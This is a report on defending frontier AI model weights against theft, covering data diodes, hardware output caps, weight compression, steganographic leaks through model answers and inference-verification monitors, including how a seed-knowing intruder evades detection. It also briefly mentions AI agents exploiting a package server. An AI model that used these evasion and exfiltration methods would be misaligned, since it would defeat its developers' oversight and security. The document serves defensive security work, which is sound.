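An ordinary fibre-optic link has a light source and a light sensor at each end. The usual way to make a diode is to remove the light source from one end and the sensor from the other, according to *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021). Someone who takes over the receiving computer still can't send anything back, because that end has no light source.

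Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built a diode for about $70. They joined two off-the-shelf converters, which turn electrical network signals into light, and covered the receiving converter's transmitter with electrical tape. The sending converter wouldn't work without incoming light, so they used a fibre splitter to feed some of its own light back to it. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, but even that is a small sum for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars or more on a training run.

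The software is harder. Much of the internet uses TCP, a protocol in which two computers exchange greetings before they send any data, and the receiver then confirms what has arrived. Across a diode the greeting never gets an answer, so the transfer never starts. Engineers get around this with a helper program on each side:

1. The helper on the sending side answers the sender as if it were the destination, and collects the data.
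2. It passes the data through the diode using a simpler protocol, UDP, which doesn't expect replies.
3. The helper on the receiving side opens an ordinary connection to the real destination and delivers the data.

In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a *unidirectional gateway* includes both hardware and software. The software can keep a copy of a database on the far side, so people there can search it without contacting the original.

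A receiver that can't reply can't ask the sender to resend missing data. Story and den Besten found that 99.99% of the losses in their Linux tests happened because the receiving program read the data too slowly. Netcat, a basic program, failed in about 6% of transfers. Three other programs completed all 10,000 test transfers once the researchers had found good settings. The two-terabyte column below extends their results for one gigabit.

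| Program | Time for one gigabit | Time for two terabytes | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| lidi | 1.61 seconds | 7 hours | 3,592, plus 887,355 in packages it depends on |
| pydiode, written for the study | 2.35 seconds | 10 hours | 1,887, plus Python's standard library |
| UDPcast | 3.98 seconds | 18 hours | 7,709 |

Ten thousand error-free transfers of one gigabit each don't rule out a few errors in a two-terabyte transfer, which is 16,000 gigabits. The receiver can detect an error by comparing a digital fingerprint of the data with one the sender supplies, but somebody then has to phone the other side to ask for the file again. Commercial suppliers don't publish reliability figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the expensive products are more reliable.

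### Which way to point it

The main users of diodes point them in opposite directions. Military and intelligence agencies often point them inward, so that information can pass from a less secret network to a more secret one but not back. Nuclear plants point them outward, so that staff elsewhere can see readings from the plant's systems but can't send those systems commands.

A formal model supports each choice. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, published in 1973, a system keeps its secrets if information can't leave it, even when an attacker controls the system. Under the Biba model, less trustworthy systems can't corrupt a more trustworthy one that receives nothing from them.

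Theft is the main worry for weights, so the diode on an enclave should normally let data in but not out. An outward diode would block remote commands, but it would also give an insider, or an intruder who got in some other way, a fast channel for sending the weights out.

Government rules for both kinds of user favour diodes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts a nuclear plant's computers into security levels. The 2022 draft of its guide puts safety and security systems at Level 4 and allows data to flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. For one-way links, the NRC prefers hardware with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the other. This is one acceptable way to meet the regulations, and a plant may propose another. The NRC issued the final version as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). Another NRC draft, from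 June 2026, lists diodes among the features that can "eliminate or control attack access".

The Australian rule *ISM-0645* requires certain diodes between a Secret or Top Secret network and public infrastructure to pass a high-assurance evaluation. Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* says guidelines from the US National Security Agency require hardware-enforced one-way transfer for any traffic between a secure US network and a high-threat one, such as the internet. Owl sells diodes, so it benefits from a strict reading of them. These rules are good evidence that careful governments trust the hardware, but they don't show how many attacks it has stopped.

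### Loading training data and code

An inward diode is very well suited to loading training data, because the lab knows in advance what it wants to send, the files are large, and nothing inside needs to send a reply. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. At lidi's speed, 10 terabytes would take about a day and a half to load. Current datasets are probably much larger, but a lab could use faster hardware or run several diodes in parallel.

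A diode is also safer than a USB drive for this job, because a drive can carry stolen files out on its return trip.

Software updates can enter the same way, but someone outside has to choose the packages and push them in. Researchers usually type a command that requests a package from the internet, and that request can't cross an inward diode. If an inward diode had been between the internet and the package server that OpenAI's agents exploited, the agents could still have taken over the server, but they couldn't have sent a request out through it. They might have looked for another way out.

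An inward diode doesn't check the contents of the files it lets in. A poisoned dataset can teach a model bad behaviour, and a malicious package can run next to the weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) warns that security between networks takes more than a diode. It lists other tools that organisations use alongside one, including content filters and detonation chambers, which open suspicious files in a sealed environment to see what they do. NRC's draft calls for plants to check that updates to equipment behind a diode contain no known malware and that nobody has altered them on the way, but a check for known malware won't catch new malware.

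The helper program on the inside is another target because it has to process whatever arrives, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can run code inside the enclave. A commercial diode has the same exposure. OPSWAT's (2024) certification document for its own product describes a Linux computer on each side of the link. A smaller program is easier to check, so a lab may well prefer pydiode's 1,887 lines to lidi, which is faster but has hundreds of thousands of lines of third-party code.

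The attacker would then receive no error messages or stolen passwords, so the malicious code would have to handle whatever it finds without instructions. That makes an attack much harder, though perhaps less so than it used to be, since AI agents are now good at navigating networks on their own. Sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or deleting the weights, could succeed without sending any data out, so the lab still needs reviewed code and offline backups.

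### Collecting logs

Logs need a one-way connection in the opposite direction, out of the protected network. Intruders tend to delete the records of what they did, and an intruder who controls the protected machines may also control the logs stored on them. At SL2, RAND already calls for logs that people can add to but not edit. At SL4 the hardware has to enforce this, and RAND's example is a diode that carries the logs to a separate network with no other connections.

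If logs leave the enclave over a one-way link, an intruder in the enclave can't reach the stored records. Such records would have helped the OPM investigators. The intruder can still switch off logging or send false entries from then on, so the log network should raise an alarm when the flow stops or changes. Owl Cyber Defense's *Addressing Secure Cross Domain Log Data Aggregation for DCO CSfC* describes a device that combines up to 32 one-way links, so a lab wouldn't need a separate collector for every group of machines.

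The separate network is essential because the diode can carry weights as easily as logs. An intruder who sent the weights through it would only have moved them to another isolated network. If the diode led to the security team's office computers instead, the weights would be on machines connected to the internet. The log network therefore needs guards and device searches like those around the enclave. A speed limit on the link would also help.

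Isolating the log network makes it harder to respond to an alarm. Software on that network can spot a theft in progress, but it can't send a command back through the diode to stop the theft. The lab could post staff at the log network around the clock with a telephone, or connect the alarm to something that carries almost no information, such as a siren. A phone call may come too late, so the lab still needs the gateway's automatic cut-off.

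### Moving finished weights

When training ends, a copy of the weights usually has to go to the machines that serve customers. Attackers are more likely to get into these machines because they handle requests from strangers. The one real advantage of a diode from the training enclave to the serving site is that it would stop those attackers from using the connection to tamper with the next model.

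A data diode used to send out a complete copy of the weights does not protect them from theft. If it were permanently connected, it would be the most dangerous connection in the building. If a lab uses one, staff should encrypt the weights first, send the key separately, and keep the fibre unplugged until the required people have approved the copy.

With those precautions, a diode has little advantage over an encrypted drive and a guard. A lab that releases a model every few weeks can manage the deliveries, and the SL5 draft already requires them between weight enclaves. A diode makes more sense when the two sites share a building and the lab updates the model often.

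### Ways around the diode

The NRC's draft says that a diode alone doesn't provide adequate protection. Attackers can get around it through the supply chain, portable media, wireless connections or physical access. An enclave with a diode therefore needs the same searches and locked ports as one with an air gap.

The simplest way around a diode is an ordinary cable. Story and den Besten ran one between their two test computers, alongside the diode, so that the sender could start and stop the receiver automatically. They also connected both machines to the campus network for remote management. These connections did no harm in an experiment on speed and reliability, but administrators of a real enclave would want the same conveniences, and any one of these connections would make the diode pointless. RAND's SL4 test for isolation would catch some of these mistakes.

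### Why serving users needs a way out

A single diode can't serve users, but a lab could install two, one for requests and one for answers. The government security manual from GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, says that diodes force incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use the same path to break in and to take information out.

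Separate one-way paths for incoming and outgoing traffic have some value for a lab. The lab can put a checker on the incoming path that accepts only properly formed requests, and a different device on the outgoing path that passes only answers, so an attacker who breaks one hasn't broken the other.

The two diodes together still make a two-way connection, though. A thief who gets malicious code in through the request path can try to send the weights out, piece by piece, as answers. The inward diode no longer guarantees secrecy, and the weights' protection depends on how much data the outgoing path can carry. RAND's SL3 example for researchers pairs an input-only interface with an output capped at 400 kilobytes an hour. That may be enough for someone who wants test scores but is far too little for a service with millions of customers.

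## Can a slow enough output connection keep the weights in?

A slow enough output connection can keep the weights in if the model is very large and its users need little data back. A public service sends out much more data, and whether a cap on output can protect the weights there depends on figures that only the companies have.

An output limit, also called an upload limit or an egress bandwidth control, caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. The cap applies regardless of who sends the data or where it goes, so it still holds after an attacker has taken over every computer inside.

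A connection fast enough to deliver a model's answers can be far too slow for copying its weights, because the weights are so much larger than the text. A token sent as a number takes about two bytes, so a thousand-word answer takes under three kilobytes. One terabyte of weights is the size of about 375 million such answers.

### How long a theft would take

The calculation is a single division:

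time to copy = effective size of the weights ÷ output the thief can use per day

The effective size of the weights is the least data that would give a thief a useful model. It is smaller than the stored size because weights can be compressed. The thief's usable output is at most the connection's cap. If the effective size is one terabyte and the usable output is one gigabyte a day, the theft takes 1,000 days.

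RAND proposes output caps for each of its top three security levels. The SL3 caps apply to alternative B, which lets researchers run any code they like next to the weights. Total output should stay below about 1% of the weights' size a year, for example 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits a second, so 400 kilobytes an hour is about as much as nine people could read without a break. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. The SL4 cap is 5% of the weights a year, enforced in hardware. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any means.

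RAND advises a wide safety margin. Copies that keep only four bits of each weight still perform decently, and a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. A developer should therefore assume that the effective size is a tenth of the stored size, or less. For a model that takes up one terabyte, the caps work out like this:

| Cap | Output per year | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if a tenth is enough |
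|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, 400 kilobytes an hour | 3.5 gigabytes | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3, one researcher's quota | 12 gigabytes | 83 years | 8 years |
| SL3, all 50 quotas | 600 gigabytes | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4, 5% a year | 50 gigabytes | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5, 50 gigabytes a month | 600 gigabytes | 20 months | 2 months |

The SL3 suggestions conflict for a model of this size. Fifty full quotas add up to 60% of the weights a year, and they would meet the 1% rule only if the model took up at least 60 terabytes. A lab with a smaller model would need fewer or smaller quotas.

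The SL5 cap is also looser than the SL4 cap for any model under 12 terabytes. RAND makes up for this with human review. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and removals should be rare. The data travels encrypted on easily destroyed media, each holding at most a hundredth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, a thief who needed 100 gigabytes would have to get at least ten discs past the reviewers. Reviewers might well miss one disc of weights labelled as test data, because both are long lists of numbers, but they are much less likely to miss ten as long as they refuse any large export whose purpose they can't check.

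If copying the weights takes two years, that is probably long enough for most purposes, since a frontier model loses much of its value in that time, but two months is too short. The intruder with the KeyPoint login stayed in OPM's network for more than 11 months, enough time to copy the effective weights five times at the SL5 rate if nobody reviewed the transfers.

### Could a public service live under a cap?

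RAND's SL3 and SL5 caps are for research and storage. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024), Ryan Greenblatt asked whether a company could also cap the output of the servers that answer customers. According to Greenblatt, many people had already thought of the idea. The post worked it out in detail and made it better known.

The argument concerns a lab's most capable model and runs roughly as follows:

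1. If the company spent vastly more computing power on running the model than on training it, it would do better to train a stronger one. Over its lifetime the model should therefore process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it saw in training, and perhaps far fewer.
2. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a developer gets the most from its training budget with about 20 training tokens per weight. This ties the number of tokens to the number of weights.
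3. Most of the tokens a model processes are ones it reads. These came from outside, so the servers don't need to send them back.
4. Much of what the model writes can stay inside too, such as its private reasoning or the drafts it rejects when it picks the best of several answers.

Greenblatt concluded that the number of tokens sent out might be about the same as the number of weights. This estimate is at the optimistic end of a wide range. If the model processed 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, it would process 2,000 tokens for every weight, and steps 3 and 4 would have to remove nearly all of them to reach that estimate.

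Greenblatt gave rough figures for GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 wrote a tenth of them, it produced about two trillion tokens every six months. At two bytes per token, that is four terabytes, while Greenblatt estimated that the compressed weights took up about one terabyte. A thief who could use all of that traffic could extract the weights in six weeks, but one who could use only 1% of it, perhaps by hiding data in real answers, would need more than 12 years.

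By the same figures, GPT-4 would have sent out about eight terabytes a year, which is 160 times RAND's SL4 cap of 50 gigabytes (5% of the model's weights). A popular model can't meet that cap unless the company shrinks its output enormously.

Greenblatt mainly proposes doing that by compressing the answers. One example assumes that GPT-6, then hypothetical, has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a short book for everyone on Earth. If each token compresses to a tenth of a bit, which Greenblatt called optimistic, the books total 10 terabytes. At two bytes a token they would total 1,600 terabytes, 16 times the size of the weights, so the example depends on the compression.

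Another way to save bandwidth is to move heavy users closer to the weights. Greenblatt suggests three zones: an inner one with the weights, a middle one where approved researchers work, and an outer one that serves customers. Researchers could pull large amounts of data into the middle zone for analysis, and a cap would limit how much data could leave that zone.

Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees, but added that these were a non-expert's guesses. The 25% figure seems about right for a mass-market product, but too pessimistic for a model that only a company's own staff use, because the company controls how much they take out.

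### Objections to the proposal

Greenblatt also posted *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter pointed out that small leaks add up. If 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte model escape in every user session, the theft takes about 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but about five months at a billion. Greenblatt replied that the method does assume total output of roughly the same size as the weights, and that this was reasonably likely for a lab's best model. A cap on total output would count the leaked bytes, but the company would have to set it high enough to allow a billion real conversations a month, so the objection is a strong one for a popular product.

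Greenblatt later wrote that the strategy had become "somewhat less compelling" because OpenAI in particular had begun to favour smaller models that do more reasoning before they answer. Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion weights. At two bytes each that is 200 gigabytes, so a thief would need a fifth of the time required for a one-terabyte model under the same cap. The reasoning can stay on the servers, which recovers some of the lost protection. A later reviewer on the forum expected models to grow again from 2026. Without published file sizes, outsiders can't tell how far that has happened.

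Staff may also need to download a lot of data. One commenter described an employee who runs thousands of automated queries and downloads all the results for analysis. Greenblatt agreed that staff could account for a large share of the output, and proposed the middle zone as a solution.

A cap on output also doesn't stop an intruder who controls the servers from running the model there, without the company's monitoring and without copying any weights. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than theft, but thinks it could still cause huge problems. The company can at least shut the intruder out once it notices.

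RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output caps, and each may have been right about a different kind of system. A cap of 400 kilobytes an hour would barely affect a researcher who wants test scores, but it would make a consumer chatbot impossible.

### Why the cap belongs in simple hardware

An intruder who takes over a router can raise any limit set in its software, so the SL4 cap has to be physical. RAND gives cables with limited bandwidth as an example. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year is about 12,700 bits a second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. A link whose circuits run at a fixed 9,600 bits a second can carry at most 38 gigabytes a year, whatever an intruder does to the software at either end.

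A slow line is also safer than a fast line with a meter. Suppose the meter allows 50 gigabytes per calendar year. An intruder could take 50 gigabytes on 31 December and another 50 on 1 January, getting the effective weights in two days instead of two years. Unused capacity on a slow line doesn't carry over. The SL5 cap has the same weakness as the meter at the end of each month, which is another reason its human reviewers matter so much.

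An upload limit is easier to check when simple equipment enforces it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one commenter argued that engineers can make stronger claims about a bandwidth limit on a simple processor than about defences that rely on modern processors and operating systems. The Redwood Research proposal adds several independent meters, which would receive a copy of the light in the outgoing fibre through passive splitters. Some of the meters would be made by unusual manufacturing processes in case someone had tampered with the standard parts. They would have no internet connection, only a display for staff to read.

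The meters also have to account for the timing of messages, because an intruder can use it to send information. Greenblatt thought engineers could keep this channel negligible, at least if the intruder did not control the computers that operate the cable.

A thief could also carry the weights out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, which would move in one trip what the SL4 line would need 20 years to send. Greenblatt imagines a data centre with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where staff work in groups of five, watch one another and go through a scanner on the way out. This is expensive, but without something like it a thief can bypass the cap.

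### One cap for everything that leaves

RAND applies the SL4 cap to all of a protected setup's connections combined, because ten lines that each carry 5% of the weights a year can together carry half of them. The total has to include the lines for logs, remote administration and backups. The cap rules out ordinary virtual desktops, because a single video stream at 10 megabits a second can carry about 39 terabytes a year, nearly 800 times the SL4 allowance for a one-terabyte model.

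Limits on individual customers have the same flaw. RAND discusses a limit of 100 tokens a second for each set of login credentials. At two bytes a token, an intruder smuggling weights out in the model's answers would need about 158 years to extract a terabyte through one account, but only 58 days through a thousand accounts.

RAND allows a lab to keep copies of the weights in multiple protected setups, and its rule appears to cap each setup's output separately. If 20 setups each released 5% of the same model in a year, an intruder who controlled all of them could take a different piece from each and assemble the whole. The lab should therefore divide one output limit among all the setups that hold the same weights.

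Data can also leave without crossing the capped connection. In a commercial cloud, a thief might copy the weights from one customer's storage to another's inside the provider's own network. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. A lab that uses cloud storage needs controls like these as well as an output limit.

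### What Anthropic has installed

Anthropic announced working controls on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, 15 months after Greenblatt's post. They were among more than 100 security controls that the company introduced or strengthened when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the bandwidth controls as preliminary and experimental. They restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft.

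Anthropic did not claim that its caps were already low enough to stop a determined thief. It expected to reach caps at which even an intruder who had compromised a large part of its systems would find it very hard to copy the weights before being caught. It gave no figure for the existing or future caps, so outsiders cannot use the formula to work out how long a theft would take.

The work had a more immediate benefit. To cap its outgoing data, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving and why, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also described the caps as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary for weights. A lab that already sends out very little data will find it much easier to disconnect completely.

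Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded state attackers who specifically target the company, and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. That exclusion still applied in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account on ai.rud.is of the company's own report. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop states that use newly discovered flaws.

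The August report lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among ten main controls on the weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so the public can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known gap. There may be good security reasons for the redactions, but 15 months after the announcement, the public evidence shows that the control exists and gives very little indication of how strong it is.

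### The SL5 draft leaves the number blank

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies even more heavily on an output limit. Its control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, requires hardware that caps the data leaving each weight enclave. The cap is meant to hold even if nobody notices the theft and every other safeguard fails. The lab must also regularly test whether data can get out, track its bandwidth use and look for hidden messages.

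Thiergart and colleagues leave the specific cap as an open question. They say a lab should set it according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that copying the weights would take unacceptably long for a thief. RAND likewise said its 5% figure needed more research.

Leaving the cap unspecified is reasonable in a first draft, since a cap that suits a 50-terabyte model would be wrong for a one-terabyte model. But a lab could set a cap that would let a thief copy the weights in a month and still claim to have followed the control. A later version should at least fix a minimum copying time and the discount to apply to the size of the weights. Two years and RAND's tenth would be a sensible starting point.

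The draft's cap is easier to apply than Greenblatt's, because the SL5 Network has no public customers. Thiergart and colleagues still make the cap conditional on models being much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and call for other controls where they aren't. They suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them and moving data-intensive systems into the enclave. Moving systems inside saves bandwidth but adds risk, because each added program gives an attacker another possible way to reach the weights.

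### What an output limit can't protect

Any cap high enough to allow useful work also lets small secrets out. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a 256-bit decryption key takes less than a third of a second to send, and a 30,000-line training pipeline takes about four hours. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to secure than its weights for this reason. A stolen key would also let an attacker get the weights without sending them through the capped connection if an encrypted copy existed somewhere less protected, so a lab should give each copy its own key.

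Small models also get little protection. Under the 5% rule, a 20-gigabyte model could send out only one gigabyte a year, or about 1.4 million tokens a day across all users. If the lab raised the cap to suit a busy service, a thief could copy the model within days. RAND warns that output limits may become impractical if future models are both small and dangerous.

A cap also can't stop distillation, training a new model on another model's answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it doesn't require the weights. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the new model clearly better at coding, hacking or biology tasks, according to ai.rud.is. If each transcript is 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total one gigabyte. At the rate Greenblatt guessed for GPT-4, a public service would send that much in about an hour.

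To make the transcripts less useful to a thief, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of what the main model writes between its uses of software tools. When Anthropic trained test models on the altered transcripts, the models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. In August the company still described these defences as "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around them.

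## How far do compression and hidden messages weaken an output limit, and what restores it?

When the weights sit behind a busy public service, a thief who compresses them can cut the copying time from about a day to a few hours. The lab can restore the lost time by compressing its own answers. It can lengthen the copying time considerably more by checking the answers for hidden data, as long as somebody acts on the alarms.

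### How much text a busy service sends

A company can't set its output limit below the traffic its customers pay for. Roy Rinberg, a Harvard researcher, estimates in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights take up about the same amount. If the limit just fit that traffic, a thief who seized the whole connection could copy the weights in about a day.

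The estimate that OpenAI's models produce about a terabyte of output a day starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about seven trillion tokens a week in November 2025. At two bytes a token, that is two terabytes a day, although Rinberg's footnote gives 500 gigabytes. Rinberg assumed that about half of the tokens were output and that OpenAI produces four times as much, which would make four terabytes a day with the two-terabyte figure. But Rinberg also thought the output share was probably lower. If it is a tenth, as a reader of the post estimated from OpenRouter's numbers, OpenAI produces about 800 gigabytes a day, so a terabyte is still a reasonable round figure. That is about 45 times the daily output that Greenblatt's 2024 figures implied for GPT-4, but it covers all of OpenAI's models, so the strongest one sends less.

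The same reader estimated a larger output for Google, which processed about a quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If a tenth of them were output, spread over ten data centres, each centre sent about 700 gigabytes a day, and traffic has grown a lot since. The reader settled on one to ten terabytes a day per data centre and one to ten terabytes for the weights, and Rinberg largely agreed. Within those ranges, copying the weights would take between 2.4 hours and 10 days, and outsiders can't narrow that estimate much.

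Another reader objected that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. This is a fair point, and a thief who takes only a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long. But a company has to leave spare capacity on the line for busy hours, and a thief could use that without displacing any customers.

### How small a stolen copy can get

RAND advised developers to assume that a thief might need only a tenth of the stored weights, or less. There is now some direct evidence on how far weights can be compressed. At the cautious end, Cloudflare's *Unweight* describes making a model's weights 22% smaller with no loss of quality, which would cut the time needed to steal them by about a fifth.

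Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far a thief could compress a model's weights by accepting some damage. A company that compresses a model to save money needs the smaller version to run quickly, which limits how much it can compress. A thief only has to get the file out, and can repair the damage afterwards with a little extra training.

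The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores about 25. The rival method is a leading technique for compressing models for deployment.

| Model | Bits per weight (normally 16) | Reduction | Score after repair | Rival method | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
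| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 | 70.5 |

The best result is the small model at 1.15 bits, which lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this a 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The larger model did much worse. At 1.52 bits it beat the rival method by 14.5 points but fell 22 points short of the original, so it was badly damaged. It also got only 50 million tokens of repair training, against a billion for the small model, so a thief who trained it for longer might do better.

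The evidence for the abstract's claim of up to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" is much thinner. It is based on how far the compressed weights drift from the originals. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the drift stayed small even at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. But Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations of the compressed model, and a model can be useless even when its weights are close to the originals on average.

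They tested no frontier model either. The larger models in their drift measurements compressed better than the smaller ones, so a frontier model may not resist compression. RAND's figure of a tenth still looks reasonable for planning, and a lab can check it by trying to compress its own weights and testing the compressed model on difficult work, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this raised the compressed size by only 3 to 10%, which hardly justifies the effort.

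### Hiding data in ordinary answers

A lab that inspects its outgoing traffic will spot raw weights immediately, so a thief has to disguise them, for example through steganography, which hides a message inside something that looks innocent. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and an intruder who controls the server can let the stolen data influence which word the model picks. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice with a customer account can collect it.

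Brown and colleagues worked out how long this might take for a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes. They assumed up to 200,000 fake accounts a day and hidden data making up a tenth of the output. Their formula gives these times:

| What each account receives daily | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The text plus one image | 4 months | 4 days |
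| The above plus half an hour of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The above plus half an hour of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The 32-fold compression goes slightly beyond the most extreme level in the MMLU tests, so the right-hand column is pessimistic. The rows matter more than the columns because video takes up tens of thousands of times as much data as text, and a connection fast enough to carry it gives the weights almost no protection.

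A lab can avoid most of this by running the language model on separate servers from the machines that produce pictures, speech and video. The language model then sends out only a text description, which the other machines turn into media. The language model's output limit can stay as tight as it would be for a text-only service, though the video model's own weights remain exposed.

One inexpensive defence is a perplexity filter, which measures how surprising text is to a language model. Adam Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposed running a small model over all outgoing data and blocking or flagging whatever doesn't look like natural language. Even a careless filter would help against a crude theft, since if it let through a gigabyte a day, stealing two terabytes would take 2,000 days.

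The filter doesn't work well against a thief who hides the data in natural-sounding text. A commenter on the post also objected that a lab able to recognise predictable text should compress it, since compression allows a hard physical limit on output. Karvonen replied that the filter is most useful when the intruder controls only some of the machines, and that a lab can both filter and compress. The filter is worth having as a first check, but it doesn't limit how much data a clever thief can hide.

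### Recomputing the answers on a trusted machine

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) does offer a ceiling. Its method uses the fact that a model's choices only look random. The server picks each token using a seed, a starting number from which a computer generates a sequence of random-looking numbers. The same model, prompt and seed will produce the same answer nearly every time.

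Checking works like this:

1. The gateway that passes answers to customers logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the log and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
3. The trusted server flags any token that the model would not have produced, and the security team investigates if the flags add up.

The check takes less computing time than writing the answer, because the trusted server already has the whole text and can process every position at once. The server also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The same check catches ordinary software faults, which might make it easier to get the budget approved.

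Chips don't always add up long lists of numbers in the same order, so the rounding differs slightly and two closely matched tokens occasionally swap places. Rinberg and colleagues found that this made the choice uncertain for about 2% of tokens. The trusted server has to tolerate these swaps, and an intruder can hide data in them.

This also makes it possible to cap how much data an intruder can hide. The intruder can hide nothing at a position where the trusted server would accept only one token, and at most one bit where it would accept two. The sum of these limits over all positions applies to every hiding method, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

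Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. For the largest, it cut the information an intruder could hide in the tokens to under 0.5% of what they could otherwise carry, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. In their example of a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of traffic a day, copying the model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

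The abstract and the introduction give different rates for how often the check flags an honest token. The rate is below 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract and 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%, in the introduction. The lower figure is probably right, because the graphs measure the rate in percent. An honest 500-token answer would contain five false flags on average at 1%, while only one such answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01%.

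### What the check misses

Even 0.01% is too high for a simple alarm on a busy service. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 rule as an alarm that went off at the first token in the rule's most serious category. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest runs of 250 answers, and it missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left the alarm policy to whoever deployed the method, so this tested the most obvious policy, not one they had recommended.

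The replacement pools weak evidence over many answers. Honest mismatches mostly happen where two tokens are nearly tied, so a mismatch is more suspicious where one token was clearly the most likely. The monitor starts with a score of 1, raises or lowers it after each answer, and triggers an alarm if it reaches 200. However long the monitor runs, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the traffic and equipment still resemble those used to set it up. In the tests, it raised no false alarms and caught the intruder who lacked the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

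An intruder who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can confine the hidden data to near-ties. On two of the four models, such leaks almost always went unnoticed over 250 answers. One leak on the 30-billion-weight Qwen model carried 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service sending a terabyte of text a day would leak about 1.9 gigabytes a day, enough to take a terabyte in 17 months or a compressed 100-gigabyte copy in under two months. A longer run might have exposed the leak, but only if the leak differed at all from ordinary noise.

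So the inference server should not have access to the seed. A lab could have a small separate device make the random choices, and the new monitor would then easily catch an intruder on the server. Hiding the model's token probabilities from customers, as Anthropic's interface already does, also helps because the accomplice in these experiments needed them to read the message. An intruder could still use a slower code that can be read from the text alone.

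The 2025 ceiling also depends on several things that an intruder would try to undermine:

- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- Nobody has compromised the trusted server, and the weights can't leave through it.
- An attacker can't predict which answers it will check.
- An attacker can't influence the seed.
- No data leaks through side channels, such as the timing of messages.

The paper's main threat model allows outside attackers to choose seeds through their requests, but an appendix assumes they can't. A lab should follow the appendix and generate the seeds itself.

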